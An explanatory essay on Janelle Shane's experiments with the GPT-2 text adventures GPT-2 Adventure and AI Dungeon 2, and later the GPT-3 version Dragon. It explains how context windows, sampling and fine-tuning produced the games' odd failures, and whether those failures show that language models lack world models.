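# Janelle Shane's experiments with AI Dungeon and GPT-2 text adventures

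## What were these games, and how did they write their stories?

Janelle Shane is a research scientist and the author of AI Weirdness, a blog about the strange things neural networks write when people give them small creative jobs, such as naming kittens. In 2019 and 2020 she played text adventure games in which a language model wrote every reply, and published the results. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by adding one predicted piece at a time.

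Shane's September 2019 post, *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming?*, is about GPT-2 Adventure, a game by Nathan Whitmore. Her December 2019 post is about AI Dungeon 2, a game by Nick Walton, and in July 2020 she repeated one of her tests on a newer version of Walton's game. Both games ran on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. They are easy to mix up, and Futurism's *Get Ye Flask* calls Whitmore's game "GPT Dungeon". But they differed in the size of the model, the stories it had learned from and how coherent they were, so it matters which game produced a given blunder.

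### What a conventional text adventure stores

In a text adventure, the computer describes a place, the player types a command such as "take lamp", and the computer describes the result. Colossal Cave Adventure and Zork, both from the 1970s, established this format. The program stores facts such as where the player is and what the player is carrying, and updates them during play. These facts are called the game state. Aaron Reed's history of the genre, *2019: A.I. Dungeon* (2021), lists characters, locations and inventory among the things a normal game tracks, along with logic for movement and combat.

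When a player types "take lamp" in a traditional text adventure, the program's parser splits the command into a verb and a noun and looks both up in a fixed vocabulary. The rule for "take" then compares the lamp's stored location with the player's. If they match, the program changes the lamp's location from "cellar" to "player" and prints a sentence that the game's author wrote in advance. Otherwise, it prints a refusal. Two hundred commands later, the player still has the lamp unless something has changed that entry. But players can only do what the author foresaw. Somebody has to specify the whole world in code, as Dong (2023) points out in a master's thesis on generating such games automatically, and the parser rejects commands outside its vocabulary.

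### How a language model writes

GPT-2 has no lamp entry to look up. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the text so far consists of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model computes

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

that is, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything before it. The surrounding program draws one token, with likelier tokens standing a better chance, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A reply of sixty tokens takes sixty such rounds. Because the draw is partly random, the same command at the same point in a story can lead to a different event each time.

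The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts until its output resembles them. Fine-tuning changes the parameters slightly, while playing a game leaves them unchanged.

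The model's only information about a particular story is therefore the text that the game's program sends it. That text and the model's reply must both fit in the context window, which for GPT-2 is 1,024 tokens. The essay *You Exist In The Long Context* equates roughly 2,000 tokens with 1,500 words, so GPT-2's window holds about 770 words. The designers of these games therefore had to decide which parts of the story so far to send back to the model on each turn, a decision the designers of Zork never faced.

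### Walton's first AI Dungeon

Walton was then a student at Brigham Young University in Utah and had been playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers. At a hackathon in March 2019, he tried to build a digital version of the person who runs the game. Reed dates the public launch to 15 April 2019, though Walton later remembered it as May. Walton's game used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Reed lists fine-tuning among the changes Walton made for the sequel, so the first game apparently ran on the model as OpenAI had released it, with no special training on adventures.

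Players picked each action from a numbered menu and could not type their own. Walton supplied the opening sentences and the first verb of each option, and the model wrote the rest. In the session that Reed reprints, the four options always begin "You attack", "You use", "You tell" and "You go", and the model's completions are often nonsense, such as attacking "with a slice of bread". mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an "Infinite" Text-Based Adventure Game* attributes the restriction to computing cost. With a menu, Walton could generate branches in advance and store them, which is impossible when every player may type something new.

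Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019) reports that after each choice the model received only the initial prompt, the last story block and the last action. The hero's sword was always in that text because the opening mentions it, but a monster from two blocks back was missing unless the latest block or the chosen action mentioned it again.

### Whitmore's GPT-2 Adventure

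Whitmore was a graduate student in neuroscience at Northwestern University, as Digital Trends reported. He modeled his project on a game in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, which a computer invents around whatever the player does. According to Engadget's *Things get weird when a neural net is trained on text adventure games* (2019), he wanted his own game to react to its player in the same way. He put it online as a Google Colab notebook, a page that runs code on Google's machines, and Shane and others were playing it by 11 September 2019.

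Whitmore collected transcripts of people playing Zork and Colossal Cave Adventure and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them until its output resembled them. A Zork transcript contains room descriptions, refusals and bits of inventory, all of which the original program produced by consulting its game state. Whitmore's model learned to imitate this text without keeping a game state, so it could print a convincing inventory without tracking any items. Shane recognised names and phrases from the old games in its replies. She also noted that GPT-2 had originally been trained on much of the internet, which helped the game handle some situations that the classics never contained.

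Players of GPT-2 Adventure typed freely instead of choosing from a menu. Whitmore wrote some ordinary code to correct the model's common mistakes, such as losing the player's location. In that respect, the game was slightly closer to a conventional one than its successor was, though corrections for known errors fall far short of a full set of rules. Its model was weaker than its successor's because OpenAI did not release the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, until November 2019, so Whitmore had to use a smaller version. The model's window held 1,024 tokens, which limited how much of the earlier session his program could send with each command.

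### AI Dungeon 2

Walton released his second game on 5 December 2019, a month after the full GPT-2 came out, and it had 100,000 players within a week. It dropped the first game's menu. "Any thing you can express in language can be your action," he wrote in *AI Dungeon 2 is Released!* (2019).

For the fine-tuning he took about 30 megabytes of stories from chooseyourstory.com, a site where amateurs publish branching fiction, and kept those written in the second person. He trained for around 1,000 steps but preferred the model from step 550, after roughly two passes through the data. The README for the game's code, *AIDungeon2*, shows how he formatted the stories. Each one became a single run of text, with an opening, a line such as "> You search for food", a paragraph with the result, the next action, and so on to an end marker. From enough of these examples, the model learned that a paragraph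 of consequences was most likely to follow a line beginning with "> You".

Thirty megabytes is less than a thousandth of the text GPT-2 was first trained on, and that earlier text still influenced the stories. One early player commented under the release post that a car and a truck had appeared in a fantasy setting.

Ordinary code processed some of the text going into and out of the model. Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that this code cut off unfinished sentences at the end of a reply and put the player's command into the second person. It also countered repetition, a persistent problem with GPT-2, by penalising words the model had already used, which made them less likely to come up again. Walton borrowed this idea from another language model, CTRL. The penalty only partly worked. When a player stuck in a loop typed "debug this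 program", the game repeatedly answered that the program worked perfectly.

Accounts differ on how much of the story the program sent back to the model. In his description of the design, Walton said that it always sent a context sentence, which established the setting, along with the most recent pairs of action and result, and that eight pairs worked well. When answering players' questions, he said it sent the last eight to ten. DeepLearning.AI's *Here Be Dragons* gives ten, citing an interview with Walton. Reed lists the eight-pair memory among the improvements of the following months, which is hard to reconcile with Walton's description of the game he had just released. Eight seems the safest figure for December 2019, and using ten would change little in what follows. A crash report posted by the user montanaflynn confirms the general form, showing that the program called the model on "story_context()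 + action", the recent story followed by the new command.

The program stored no game state apart from the text of the story. Walton said at the time that "the only world model is the actions and text that's been generated". A month later he told Harris that GPT-2, in learning to predict words, "also learns a model of the world", so that a stabbing in the story makes a death more likely. These remarks are compatible because the model's parameters can hold general expectations about stabbings, while the fact that a particular character was stabbed ten minutes ago is available only from the transcript, and only while the program keeps sending the model the sentence describing it.

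### One command, from keyboard to reply

Reed reprints a session that begins "You are Ragnar, a wizard living in the kingdom of Larion" and gives Ragnar a staff and a spellbook. Ragnar soon searches a ruin and finds "a small book with an old leather cover", and the player types "read the book".

The program turns the player's command into "> You read the book." and places it after the context sentence and the recent exchanges. It converts the whole text to tokens and runs the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program lowers the probability of words already used, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is long enough. It then trims any unfinished sentence, prints the rest and saves the command and reply as the latest exchange. In Reed's session, Ragnar opens the book and finds it written in a language no human could understand. The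 reply is about the right book because the sentence about the leather cover was still in the input. No rule checked whether Ragnar had the book. If the player had typed "read the newspaper", the model would have continued from that instead, quite possibly by adding a newspaper to the story.

A rough calculation shows how long the leather-bound book stays in the model's input. Suppose the context sentence takes 30 tokens, each command 5 and each reply 60, so one exchange takes 65. Once eight exchanges have built up, the input is 30 + (8 × 65) + 5 = 555 tokens, and it grows to 615 as the model writes its reply. These round numbers are invented but of the right order, since the session in montanaflynn's crash report held 581 tokens when the machine ran out of memory. Call the exchange in which Ragnar finds the book exchange 1, and suppose nobody mentions the book again.

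| Player's turn | Exchanges in the input | Tokens in the input | Book in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 to 8 | 555 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 to 9 | 555 | No |

On turn 10, the text given to the model no longer includes the book. If the player now types "open the leather book", the model has only those words about the book to work from and will make up the rest. If the game kept ten exchanges instead of eight, this would happen on turn 12. Even the model's whole window would hold only 14 exchanges of this length, so the book would drop out on turn 16. Mentioning the book every few turns keeps it in the text, since each mention restarts the count. A later version of the game added a "remember" command for keeping such facts in the text.

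Ragnar's staff, by contrast, can reappear intact after he breaks it. The staff is mentioned in the context sentence, which the program sends every time and never revises. If Ragnar snaps the staff on turn 3, the input from turn 12 onward no longer includes the accident but still says he has a staff. A model that continues this text faithfully will describe the staff as unbroken. Zork would have changed one entry on turn 3, and the staff would have stayed broken.

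The model sometimes makes mistakes even when it has the relevant text. One of the first players of AI Dungeon 2 described exchanges in which the game placed someone to the left, the player typed "go right", and the reply had the player walk right, towards that person. The sentence placing the person on the left was only one exchange old, so the program had sent it to the model.

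## What went wrong when Shane played GPT-2 Adventure?

Shane's AI Weirdness post of 11 September 2019 was about Whitmore's GPT-2 Adventure and mentioned AI Dungeon only in passing. The unreadable sign, the missing inventory and the unhelpful giraffe therefore all come from Whitmore's game.

Shane published excerpts with her comments between them, because the full adventures were much too long for the post. The excerpts show which kinds of failure occurred but not how often. She did not report repeating a command to see whether the reply changed, or inspecting the text the program sent to the model. Any explanation of why a particular reply went wrong is therefore inferred from the transcript and from how GPT-2 works.

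Most of these inferences depend on how much of the story the model received on each turn, and the available accounts don't give an amount. In Digital Trends' *The world's most freakishly realistic text-generating A.I. just got gamified* (2019), Whitmore described giving the model the player's current location and latest action, then having it predict the consequence. Rayne, whose article *This AI 'choose your own adventure' game literally writes itself* draws on Whitmore's blog, wrote that the model also needed some earlier context, such as the previous room. Sending it the whole story could revive an enemy the player had already killed, presumably because the text still included the sentences about the living enemy. Freiknecht and Effelsberg built their own system on Whitmore's idea and wrote in *Procedural Generation of Interactive Stories using Language Models* (2020) that passages already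 played formed the input for the next ones.

### Places that changed without warning

Shane's game opened with the player floating in space "like a balloon". When she typed "look up", the game put her in a "labyrinth of twisty little passages, all alike". When she typed "walk north", she was on the south side of a chasm, and a troll stepped out from beneath a bridge. The game had changed her location after both commands, though only the second was a movement.

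A little later, Shane was in a large room with passages to the east and west and a wall of broken rock to the south. Four commands later, though she hadn't tried to move, "look around" gave a description of a large room with passages to the south and east and the broken rock to the north. This was presumably meant to be the same room. Zork would have printed the same stored description both times.

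The training transcripts are a likely source of these jumps. The twisty passages and the troll at the bridge both come from Colossal Cave Adventure. In a transcript of that game, a room description follows most successful movements and every plain "look", so a new room was a likely continuation of "look up". The maze may have been especially likely, since the original game prints the same sentence for room after room there. The transcripts indirectly contain the map, because the original program used it to move the player, but a model can learn what a room description looks like without learning how the rooms connect. Shane did not compare the replies she got with Whitmore's transcripts, which would be needed to test this explanation.

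The transcripts are probably not the only cause. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, listed "unnatural topic switching" among the model's faults months before Whitmore fine-tuned it on old games. Freiknecht and Effelsberg also saw frequent changes of subject in stories from the larger GPT-2 models, which they had not fine-tuned.

Whitmore's correcting code evidently missed some of these jumps. Robitzki described the same problem in *A Neural Network Dreams up This Text Adventure Game as You Play*. When he played, the game moved him through chambers and corridors whether or not he wanted to go.

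### Facts that could not be retrieved

The rearranged room had a sign on the wall that read "Stop! Pay troll!" Shane typed "read sign", and the game replied that the sign was very simple. When she insisted, it replied that "we" now had all fifteen treasures and should go back into the cave for the end game. She said that this was awesome but that she still wanted to know what the sign said, and the game's third reply put her in a gazebo.

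The sign's words had appeared on Shane's screen immediately before the first attempt. If the program sent GPT-2 the description of the current room, as Whitmore's account implies, those words were in the model's input when it wrote "The sign is very simple", so forgetting is a poor explanation of the first failure. To answer correctly, GPT-2 had to pick the right words out of its input and give them a high probability, but a vague remark about the sign was also a plausible continuation.

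By the third attempt, the sign may really have dropped out of the input, but the transcript doesn't show whether it had. The word "gazebo" had first appeared five commands earlier, in a reply about giraffes. It may have come up again because that older text was still in the input, or only because gazebos were common in the training transcripts.

Shane had similar trouble checking her possessions. She typed "check inventory" three times and got "Done", then "There is an interesting loot here", then "You are in the bag case". When she asked what the loot was, the game repeated her question.

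The game had no stored inventory, but Shane's wording may also have been to blame. Zork's own command is "inventory", or "i" for short, so "check inventory" was probably rare in the transcripts. In *AI generated text adventure*, on an interactive-fiction forum, one player had the impression that results improved after switching from "get" to "take". Shane could easily have tested her own wording by typing "inventory" to see whether something like a proper list came back, but she did not report trying this.

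When a player puts one object inside another in Zork, the program changes the first object's stored location and then prints "Done". GPT-2 Adventure gave Shane the same reply to "put giraffe in backpack", where it seemed appropriate, and to "check inventory", where it made no sense. The game had no stored location to change in either case.

As a partial remedy, Freiknecht and Effelsberg's own system kept the inventory and story progress in ordinary code, and inserted the names of companions and items into the generated paragraphs so that they stayed in the story. This slightly improved coherence, measured by how well a story kept to its topics. The result fits the idea that some facts get lost because they are missing from the recent text. But it is weak evidence about Shane's session, because players of the other system chose actions from a menu, and the sign's words were probably in her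 model's input anyway.

### Things that existed because Shane named them

GPT-2 Adventure answered two commands that Zork would have refused. At the chasm, Shane typed "ask Harry Potter to try walking across the rainbow". Although the game had not mentioned Harry Potter, it replied that he couldn't, because the rainbow was extremely wide. She then asked "the giraffe" for directions, and the game replied that the giraffe was already wearing a visor.

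Shane compared this with Visual Chatbot, a research demonstration that answered questions about photographs. In AI Weirdness' *The Visual Chatbot* (2018), she found that it almost always answered yes to "Do ... have ...?" questions, even when asked whether bunnies had spaceships or lightsabers. It also described a stick on dirt as a bird standing on a rock in the snow. Most of its training images contained a person, an animal or some other subject, and she suspected that none of them showed an empty scene. She thought the game had a related problem, because its training data was written by people and had not prepared it for players who asked about things that weren't there.

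This explanation seems to fit Visual Chatbot better than the game. Whitmore's model was trained on Zork transcripts, which contain plenty of refusals. A more direct cause is probably that the player's command became part of the text the model had to continue. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of whatever text it received. In ordinary writing, a sentence about asking a giraffe for directions usually leads to more about the giraffe, and rarely to a denial that the giraffe is there. Shane could have checked this by asking about many absent objects, some named in Zork and some not, and counting the refusals.

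The two programs also differ in what makes an answer wrong. A photograph doesn't depend on the question, so anyone can look and see that the rabbit has no spaceship. GPT-2 Adventure had only its text, so Shane put a giraffe in the game by typing "giraffe". Whitmore considered this a strength. He told Digital Trends that he could type "eat rock" or "ride sheep", commands no conventional author would have bothered to program, and the game would "just go with it". On the next turn Shane typed "look at the giraffes" and the game replied "The gazebo has disappeared", which is harder to defend.

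### Rules made up on the spot

One of the game's replies read, "If you don't get killed, you are toast". Shane typed "Eat the toast." The game replied that the toast tasted like a steak and that a steak was perfectly fine.

Simple movement was less reliable. One reply described paths north and south and a steep pathway climbing southwest. "Go north" and "go south" both produced "I don't know how to do that". "Go southwest" worked, but the climbing pathway took Shane down into a valley.

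The model had no rules for eating or movement and only predicted what text was likely to come next. A line about eating toast is far more likely to be followed by a description of its taste than by an objection that the toast was a figure of speech. Old parsers rejected so many commands that refusals are common in the transcripts, which made "I don't know how to do that" a fairly likely reply to almost anything. The first refusal may also have made the second more likely, since GPT-2 was prone to repetition.

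The random draw of tokens is another possible cause. Shane showed one attempt in each direction, and a second "go north" might have succeeded.

Players could change the amount of randomness through a setting called temperature. If the model gives token *i* a score zᵢ, the program calculates the token's probability as

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose one token is four times as likely as another at T = 1. At T = 0.6 it is 4^(1/0.6), or about ten times, as likely. Lower temperatures therefore favour the most predictable text, while higher ones give unlikely words more of a chance. Shane advised players who found the game repetitive to try 0.6 or 1.0. The higher value is the more obvious cure for repetition, but neither could give the model a map.

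The strangest reply in the post, to "check for loot", was a list of further commands that began with checking for gold, a torch and a bone and went on to "Do chest compressions again". Rayne reported that Whitmore's model imitated the player's lines in the transcripts as well as the game's, and that he cut off the output to remove the imitated player's lines. Some may have escaped the cut here. The move from treasure chests to first aid probably came from the word "chest", which is associated with both in GPT-2's original training text, though the transcript can't confirm this.

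### How Shane used the faults

Shane compared playing the game to being in a dream. Her location changed without warning, text was hard to read, and the rooms were so familiar that it was "as if I'm dreaming about playing them again". The title of her post refers to lucid dreaming, in which sleepers know that they are dreaming and can sometimes steer what happens. Robitzki also called the game dreamlike. The comparison captures the experience of playing, but it does not explain the game's replies, and Shane did not claim that it did.

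The word "lucid" fits because Shane learned to steer the game. She used the giraffe effect by always checking for diamonds and never for traps, since mentioning either one made it likely to appear.

To escape from danger, Shane typed "In a large bowl, combine butter and sugars", which was usually enough to move her somewhere else. This probably worked because the line looks nothing like Zork and much like the recipes in GPT-2's original training text, so it steered the continuation away from the troll. She did not print the replies, so it is unclear whether she usually ended up in a kitchen or another cave. Robitzki, stuck in a coal mine, typed "TELEPORT to Mars", and it worked. The game did not accept every command, though, since he had just failed several times to drink the water in a cannon.

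Her other method was to give herself a mission. Whitmore told Digital Trends that the game could produce new environments but no overall plot, and Shane found that without a goal the caves and chasms began to blend together. She decided to put together a picnic and kept typing "check for food" until she got a sack containing a lunch and a clove of garlic. The sack, an item from Zork, belonged to a horse, which agreed to join her. Another time she demanded a mission and received some code in PHP, a programming language for websites. She decided her mission was to build a website, but then a unicorn stole her laptop. Zork has no laptops, so this material presumably came from the web pages in GPT-2's original training.

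The published accounts don't mention anything in Whitmore's program that recorded that Shane was planning a picnic. She remembered it herself, and every time she typed "check for food" she put the subject back into the text the model continued.

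## What changed with AI Dungeon 2 and then with GPT-3?

Shane liked Walton's game much more than Whitmore's. Her December 2019 post on AI Weirdness began by recalling GPT-2 Adventure as "incoherent and dreamlike", with its slippery signs and circular passages. The post's title, *Play AI Dungeon 2. Become a dragon. Eat the moon.*, recommends the new game and names two things it let her do. In *This Roleplaying AI Makes a Great Dungeon Master*, Robitzki also found the game a great improvement. He credited the larger model with keeping track of settings and characters, although the game named every character in his story Dan.

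### Skeletons, orcs and the moon

Using Data's *Eat the moon* reprints several of Shane's exchanges, edited together from the post and a thread she tweeted the day after the game came out. The editing may have removed commands between them, so the excerpts are better evidence of how the game handled a single command than of how long it could keep a story consistent.

When Shane asked a few skeletons guarding a small wooden door to please let her through, they immediately complied. When she met a band of orcs, she typed "ask if you can join the orc band". The game replied that the orcs didn't want to fight anymore and offered her a place as their drummer. The model had continued the story as though "band" meant a musical group, a pun much like the edible toast in GPT-2 Adventure. This time the story still made sense, because the pun gave the orcs a reason to stop fighting.

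While playing as a dragon, Shane typed "Join the Great British Bakeoff", after the television baking contest. In one reply she joined, won, ate cake, slept, dreamed of cake and decided to go back to her crag. The crag suggests that the reply still reflected her role as a dragon. As she had with Whitmore's game, she credited GPT-2's original training on internet text for the result. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *This AI text adventure generator lets you do anything you want*, she also stole recipes from giraffes, which are unrelated to the giraffe in Whitmore's game.

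Shane's favourite command was "Eat the moon". She had just typed "Transform into a dragon", and the game's reply had her flying through the sky, looking at the sun and the blackness of space. In response to her new command, she flew to the moon, ate it and felt "very full afterwards". Shane liked that her ways of solving a problem weren't limited to what a programmer had imagined.

### Why the game said yes so often

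The game let the player eat the moon, and the judges of the baking contest didn't object either. This is probably partly because of how the model received commands. Walton's program turned "Eat the moon" into "> You eat the moon.", which describes the eating as already under way, so a reply that the moon was too big would have contradicted the previous line.

The stories Walton used for fine-tuning probably had the same effect. Readers of branching fiction can choose only the options its author wrote, so nearly every choice advances the story. Those stories would therefore have contained far fewer failed commands than Whitmore's Zork transcripts.

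Players soon learned to work around this. Rock Paper Shotgun advised putting "attempt to" before every command, because otherwise the game jumped straight to success and the story had fewer twists. The Ragnar session in Reed's *2019* contains a similar contrast. When the player typed "see if I can fly", Ragnar fell straight down and succeeded only on a second try. When the player told him to use his magic to rebuild a library and regenerate a lost book, he did it at once. "You see if you can fly" leaves the result open, so a fall is a plausible continuation. These examples fit the advice but only illustrate it, since there is just one of each wording and both replies involved a random draw.

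The skeletons' cooperation needs a slightly different explanation, because Shane wrote only that she asked, which left them free to refuse. She reported that asking nicely "works pleasingly often", which implies that it sometimes failed, though none of the reprinted exchanges shows this. The model seems to have tended to generate cooperative characters even when the command allowed for a refusal.

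The game also did not always produce everything the player asked for. The same excerpts include a session by the novelist Robin Sloan, who reached an icy field and typed "wait a thousand years". The ice melted. Sloan then typed "wait until civilization has died and the earth is empty", and the reply began by agreeing. But after another thousand years of walking through the wilderness, he came across a small village whose inhabitants seemed happy and healthy. Sloan had just entered the command about the empty earth, so it was still in the model's input.

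Mark Sample, a digital humanities scholar, called the game "a sponge that accepts all interactions" on his blog, Sample Reality. It let him fly a dragon's corpse to Seattle. He thought it was excellent at grammar and meaning but weaker at ontology, by which he meant what sorts of things exist and what can happen to them. A locked door is no obstacle if typing "unlock the door with my key" supplies the key, so the game's difficulty depended largely on the player's restraint.

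Shane's favourite feature was the custom prompt, which she called "the real gold" of the game. Instead of choosing one of Walton's settings, players could write their own opening, deciding who they were and what sort of story they were in, and the model would continue from there. Rock Paper Shotgun's writer had less luck with custom prompts. His attempts at fan fiction about the site deteriorated until they weren't worth sharing, possibly because GPT-2's training text contained much less about the site's staff than about subjects such as dragons and baking.

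### The goose test

Shane also played AI Dungeon as a goose to find the game's limits. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reports that she first wrote about this in December 2019 and repeated the experiment in July 2020. She told the magazine that "the difference in coherence is striking." She said the game was "much better at remembering that I have wings and a beak" the second time, and that she got around by flying.

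A goose is a good choice for such a test because most stories written in the second person have a human hero, who opens doors by hand. To keep the player a goose, the model has to depart from this pattern repeatedly, including in replies to commands that don't mention geese.

It is harder to tell what improved, because Publishers Weekly quotes no replies from either round and doesn't explain how Shane introduced the goose. If she put it in a custom prompt, there are two possible explanations. If the program sent this prompt to the model on every turn, as it did with the context sentence in Walton's own settings, the December model sometimes wrote about a human despite having the word "goose" in its input. The better result in July would then mean that the model was making better use of its input. If the program instead let the prompt drop out as the story grew, the word may have been missing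 from the December model's input, and the improvement would mean that the model was getting more input in July.

The magazine also doesn't name the model she used in July. It was probably GPT-3, since she went on to praise the longer prompts and "much larger memory" of the new version. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 that spring. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the GPT-2 in AI Dungeon 2. Players could pay $10 a month for Dragon, the version of the game that ran on GPT-3.

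Shane discussed GPT-3's memory, meaning its context window, in *Which AI-generated personality quiz are you*, an AI Weirdness post about quizzes she had made with the model. She wrote that GPT-3 "looks at much more text when deciding what to write next" and gave the amount as 2,048 tokens, or about 1,000 words, though the usual conversion gives closer to 1,500. The window was twice as large as GPT-2's, and she had room to include two complete five-question quizzes as examples before asking for a third.

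However, AI Dungeon 2 had left much of GPT-2's context window unused. A larger window could help the goose only if the game's program sent the model more of the story, and the published accounts of Dragon don't include how much it sent.

### What else had changed by July 2020

More than the model changed between Shane's two rounds. By Dragon's release, Walton and his brother Alan had founded a company, Latitude, to develop the game. When Walton announced the new version on the AI Dungeon blog, he listed "more complex systems for world memory" and better handling of the model's output among the features already added. Reed describes buttons that let players pin facts, which the program sent to the model with every command.

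Latitude had also fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on data from AI Dungeon. If that data included players' stories, it probably contained many non-human heroes, perhaps including geese. The GPT-3 version in Shane's comparison therefore had a larger model, a longer window, different fine-tuning and new memory features. Publishers Weekly doesn't say whether she pinned the fact that she was a goose.

Two researchers learned how much pinning could do when they tried to play as a unicorn in the GPT-2 version of the game. Their opening was the text about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes that OpenAI had used to demonstrate GPT-2. In one run, an explorer massacred the herd. The researchers tried to continue as the only survivor, seeking revenge, but the game kept treating "you" as a human. They then used the "alter" command, which let players rewrite the game's text, to state that the explorer was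 talking to a unicorn. This also failed, and they had to go back to the opening.

In another round they used the "remember" command to store that the player was a unicorn. The program then included this fact in every call to the model, and they could get replies that plausibly assumed a non-human hero. GPT-2 itself had not changed, so a memory feature could produce the kind of improvement Shane noticed without GPT-3.

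"Alter" failed even though the corrected sentence was presumably in the input when the model wrote its next reply. One mention of a unicorn may not have been enough to outweigh a page of story that read as though the hero were human. The two rounds were different stories, though, so a better start may have contributed to the researchers' success, along with the repeated reminder.

Some evidence suggests that the model mattered too. Walton told Publishers Weekly that he saw a "huge increase in quality" and that players could tell very clearly when Latitude switched them to GPT-3. He also mentioned A/B tests in his announcement, which compare results from users given different versions of a product. If the rest of the program stayed the same, such a test would separate the model's effect from that of the memory features, which Shane's two rounds, seven months apart, could not do. However, Walton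 was selling subscriptions to Dragon, and he gave no figures from the tests. As an example of Dragon's abilities, he offered a story that he said stayed coherent for hundreds of actions, but he conceded that he might have cherry-picked it slightly.

In July 2020 the ordinary game still used GPT-2, so Shane could have compared it with Dragon more fairly by playing the same goose opening several times on each model, with nothing pinned. This would have shown how much of the improvement came from the switch to Dragon.

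### An android becomes a chicken

Christoph Bartneck, who studies how people interact with robots, had a much worse time and concluded, "It is scary how bad GPT-3 is." In *AI Dungeon*, a post on his website, he published a short session that he attributed to GPT-3. He played Paco, an android with a laser pistol in the futuristic city of Zail. When Paco was in a room with two guards, Bartneck told the game to turn the guard into a chicken, but it turned Paco into one instead. Paco then laid an egg, listened to a whale song and ended up in a chicken coop.

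Forgetting is an unlikely cause. The guards had appeared in the reply immediately before the command, and the whole session is only eight commands long, so even the December 2019 program would have kept all of it in the input. The model applied the change to the wrong character, Paco, perhaps because second-person stories are mostly about things that happen to "you".

Some of the other nonsense came from the input. The transcript contains the commands "You whale song", "You farmer is a whale" and "You chickens fly away", apparently because the program added "You" to the front of phrases that weren't actions. The game also had a "Story" mode for typing narration, which would have suited the sentence about the farmer better. The next reply left out the whale and described an ordinary chicken farmer, so a command could fail to change the story if its wording was garbled enough.

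It is also uncertain whether Bartneck was playing with GPT-3. His post is undated, and he doesn't mention paying for a subscription. A commenter in MetaFilter's *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020) warned that players had to turn on Dragon in the settings. Even then, according to the same comment, the first reply always came from GPT-2, to stop people from using the game for automated access to GPT-3. A forum comment is weak evidence for how Latitude's program worked, but it suggests how Bartneck could have mistaken GPT-2 for GPT-3. If he had Dragon on, his chicken example shows that the larger model could still confuse two characters in consecutive lines; otherwise, it shows a failure of GPT-2.

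### Choosing among the replies

Bartneck seems to have kept every reply he got, but Latitude had added tools that let players undo a turn, edit the text or ask for another reply. In Reed's session, the player writes that Ragnar's mind is vibrating with an alien frequency, and the game adds that he feels weak and tired. The player asks for a new version, in which Ragnar feels stronger and more energetic than ever, and then has him try to fly. If the player had kept only the final text, a reader would have seen a hero discovering his powers, with no sign that the game had first described him as weak and tired.

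This kind of selection makes published stories a poor guide to the average reply, but Shane considered it the right way to use the technology. She told Publishers Weekly that the best applications of GPT-3 would be "the human-edited and human-supervised ones", since not every response was interesting or useful and some were "downright offensive". She did not expect it to replace human writers. The same article describes Emily Bellavia, who wrote the fantasy novel *Lady Emilia Stormbringer* by passing the story back and forth with the game. The novel's title page credits Dragon as the writer and Bellavia as the director.

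## Do the sessions show that language models have no world model?

In Reed's *2019*, "world model" means the stored facts and rules of a conventional game. AI researchers usually use the phrase to mean a language model's internal representation of what exists in a situation and how actions change it. A game program that stores no inventory could still run on a language model that represents who is holding what.

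Shane's examples could therefore support three claims. The first is that the game program keeps no facts outside the text of the story. The second is that the model cannot use text the program no longer sends it. The third is that the model forms no representation of the situation, even from text it does receive. Only the third is about a world model in the researchers' sense.

### What the design of the games settles

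The storage claim was true of AI Dungeon 2 when it came out. Reed states it directly: "Nothing was kept track of or simulated in the traditional sense." The claim became less exact in autumn 2020, when Latitude added a quest tracker, a separate model trained to detect phrases such as "at last, you have claimed the sword!" A program that records a finished quest keeps at least one fact outside the story. GPT-2 Adventure is less clear, because Whitmore's code for correcting a lost location may have stored the name of the room.

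The forgetting claim follows from how a language model works, since a sentence missing from the input cannot directly affect the next token. But it can still have an indirect effect through later text. If a troll breaks the hero's arm and later replies keep mentioning a sling, the model can still infer an injury after the troll is no longer in the input.

The sessions do not show whether GPT-2 represents anything equivalent to "the chest is now empty" when it calculates the next token.

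### Intra, a game with stored facts

The storage claim is about the program, so a programmer can make it false without changing the language model. In Ian Bicking's 2025 text adventure Intra, for example, ordinary code stores facts such as which room the player is in and which exits are closed, while a language model interprets commands and writes the prose.

The model first rewrites the player's command as an attempt. If a player types that two characters, Marta and Ama, get into a disagreement, the model changes the command so that the player tries to provoke one. In AI Dungeon 2, by contrast, "Eat the moon" entered the story as something already happening.

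The program then sends the model the situation, the attempted action, a random dice roll and a fixed list of questions. Before determining the outcome, the model has to answer whether the action is possible, whether it is trivially easy, what success and failure would look like, and how difficult the action is.

Under the instructions for a room called the Foyer, any attempt to unlock the door or use its computer pad succeeds. The model must then add to its reply a tag that names the room beyond, the Hollow Atrium. When the program reads this tag, it removes the stored restriction on entering that room. The door then stays unlocked even if the sentence about unlocking it later drops out of the model's input.

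Intra stores only some of what happens. Many outcomes add sentences to the story without changing any stored fact, and actions have no general way to change the player's inventory. The model could also write the tag at the wrong time and unlock the door by mistake, and the program would keep it unlocked.

*MemWM* (2026) describes a related research system that extracts lasting facts and rules from an interaction's history, then finds those relevant to the latest action and adds them to the model's input. This gets around forgetting, but the model still has to use the facts it receives.

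### How strong the sessions are as evidence

Failures help test whether a language model has a world model only when the model probably had the relevant text, as with the unreadable sign. If an object disappears after twenty commands, the program may just have stopped sending the model the sentence about it.

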